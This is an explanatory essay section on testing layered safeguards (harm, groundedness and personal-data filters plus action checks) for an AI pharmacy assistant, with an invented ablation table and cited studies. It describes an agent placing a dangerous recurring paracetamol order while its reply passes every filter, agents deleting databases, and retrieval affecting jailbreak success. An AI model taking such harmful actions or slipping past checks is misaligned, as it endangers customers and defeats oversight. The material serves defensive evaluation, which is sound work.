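An agent can do serious harm without producing a harmful sentence. Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant place orders, and a customer asks it to make sure he never runs out of paracetamol. The assistant sets up a weekly delivery of ten packs and replies, "Your regular order is in place." The reply passes all three layers because it is harmless, matches the order record and contains no personal data. But after a month, the customer could have about forty packs at home, which is a dangerous amount.

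Agents with wider access can do much more damage. Yang's examples are deleting a company's live database and publishing a password, each of which takes one command. The states' suits also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

These cases need a check on each action before it happens, rather than on the text that describes it afterwards. Fixed rules work better on actions than on prose, because a program can read the product, quantity and date in an order. The pharmacy's ordering software could refuse orders above a set number of packs per customer per month, whatever the model requests, and anything hard to reverse could need a person's approval.

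The rules in Yang's study match known dangerous patterns, which helps to explain why they did so badly on unfamiliar actions. A list of permitted actions would be safer because it would block anything new by default. It would also make the agent less useful, but a pharmacy's agent needs only a few actions.

### Testing the layers together

Separate scores for each layer can't show how many bad answers get past all of them, so the pharmacy has to test the layers together on one set of answers. It could collect 1,000 answers with retrieval on and label each for harm, support from the cited sources, and excess data. Bad answers are rare in ordinary traffic, so it would have to add some deliberately. The set should include the stored record of each conversation, because excess data may appear only in the log.

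Safety tests must be run with retrieval on because it can make unsafe answers either more or less likely. When An and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B documents, ordinary harmful questions drew unsafe answers more often, but prompts they had optimised to break its safeguards without documents mostly failed.

People should do the labelling, or at least check it. Kim and colleagues found that models marking other models' answers overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Labels from a model would therefore tend to hide the misses that this test is meant to find.

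The pharmacy then runs the set with all the layers on, and again with each layer turned off in turn. In this invented result, 300 of the answers are bad and 700 are good.

| Layers running | Bad answers that get through | Good answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 26 | 28 |
| No harm filter | 83 | 28 |
| No groundedness check | 120 | 7 |
| No personal data filter | 81 | 21 |

The harm filter stops 57 bad answers that nothing else would, and here it stops no good ones. The groundedness check stops 94, but it also stops 21 good answers. The pharmacy shouldn't rank the layers by these counts alone, because the 57 include answers that give dangerous doses, while many of the 94 may be harmless mistakes about food or packaging.

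The same method can show when a layer adds nothing to the others. Yang added a pack of cloud-computing rules that cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught no dangerous action that a panel of three judges had missed. A buyer who compared only the layers' separate scores would have thought the pack was worth buying.

Estimating how often both checks miss the same answer takes a larger sample. If 50 of the answers are both harmful and unsupported, and each relevant check misses 10% of them, the expected number that both miss is 0.5 if the checks are independent and about three if their correlation is 0.5. That difference could easily be chance. With 400 such answers, the expected numbers are 4 and 22. If n such answers contain no joint misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, so it takes 300 without one to be reasonably confident that the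 rate is below 1%.

The pharmacy also has to decide what counts as a catch. Some of the checks in Yang's study could refer an action to a person instead of blocking it, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those referrals counted as catches or misses. Referring a question to a pharmacist is a safeguard during the day, but overnight it is one only if the product withholds the answer until somebody can read it.

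The pharmacy should then split the results by language and by type of customer, such as people under 50kg, people with liver disease and carers asking on someone else's behalf. In the Turkish example, the overall joint miss rate was 1.8%, but the rate for one group was 16%. A set drawn from ordinary traffic may contain only a handful of Turkish answers, so the pharmacy should collect a few hundred. The set should also include reworded and misspelt versions of the same question. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when doctors changed details of a case that made no difference to the right advice.

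Finally, the test is valid only for the models it was run on. In one of Yang's collections, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model from the one requested, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the technical record. The pharmacy should log that field for every check and repeat the test when its value changes.
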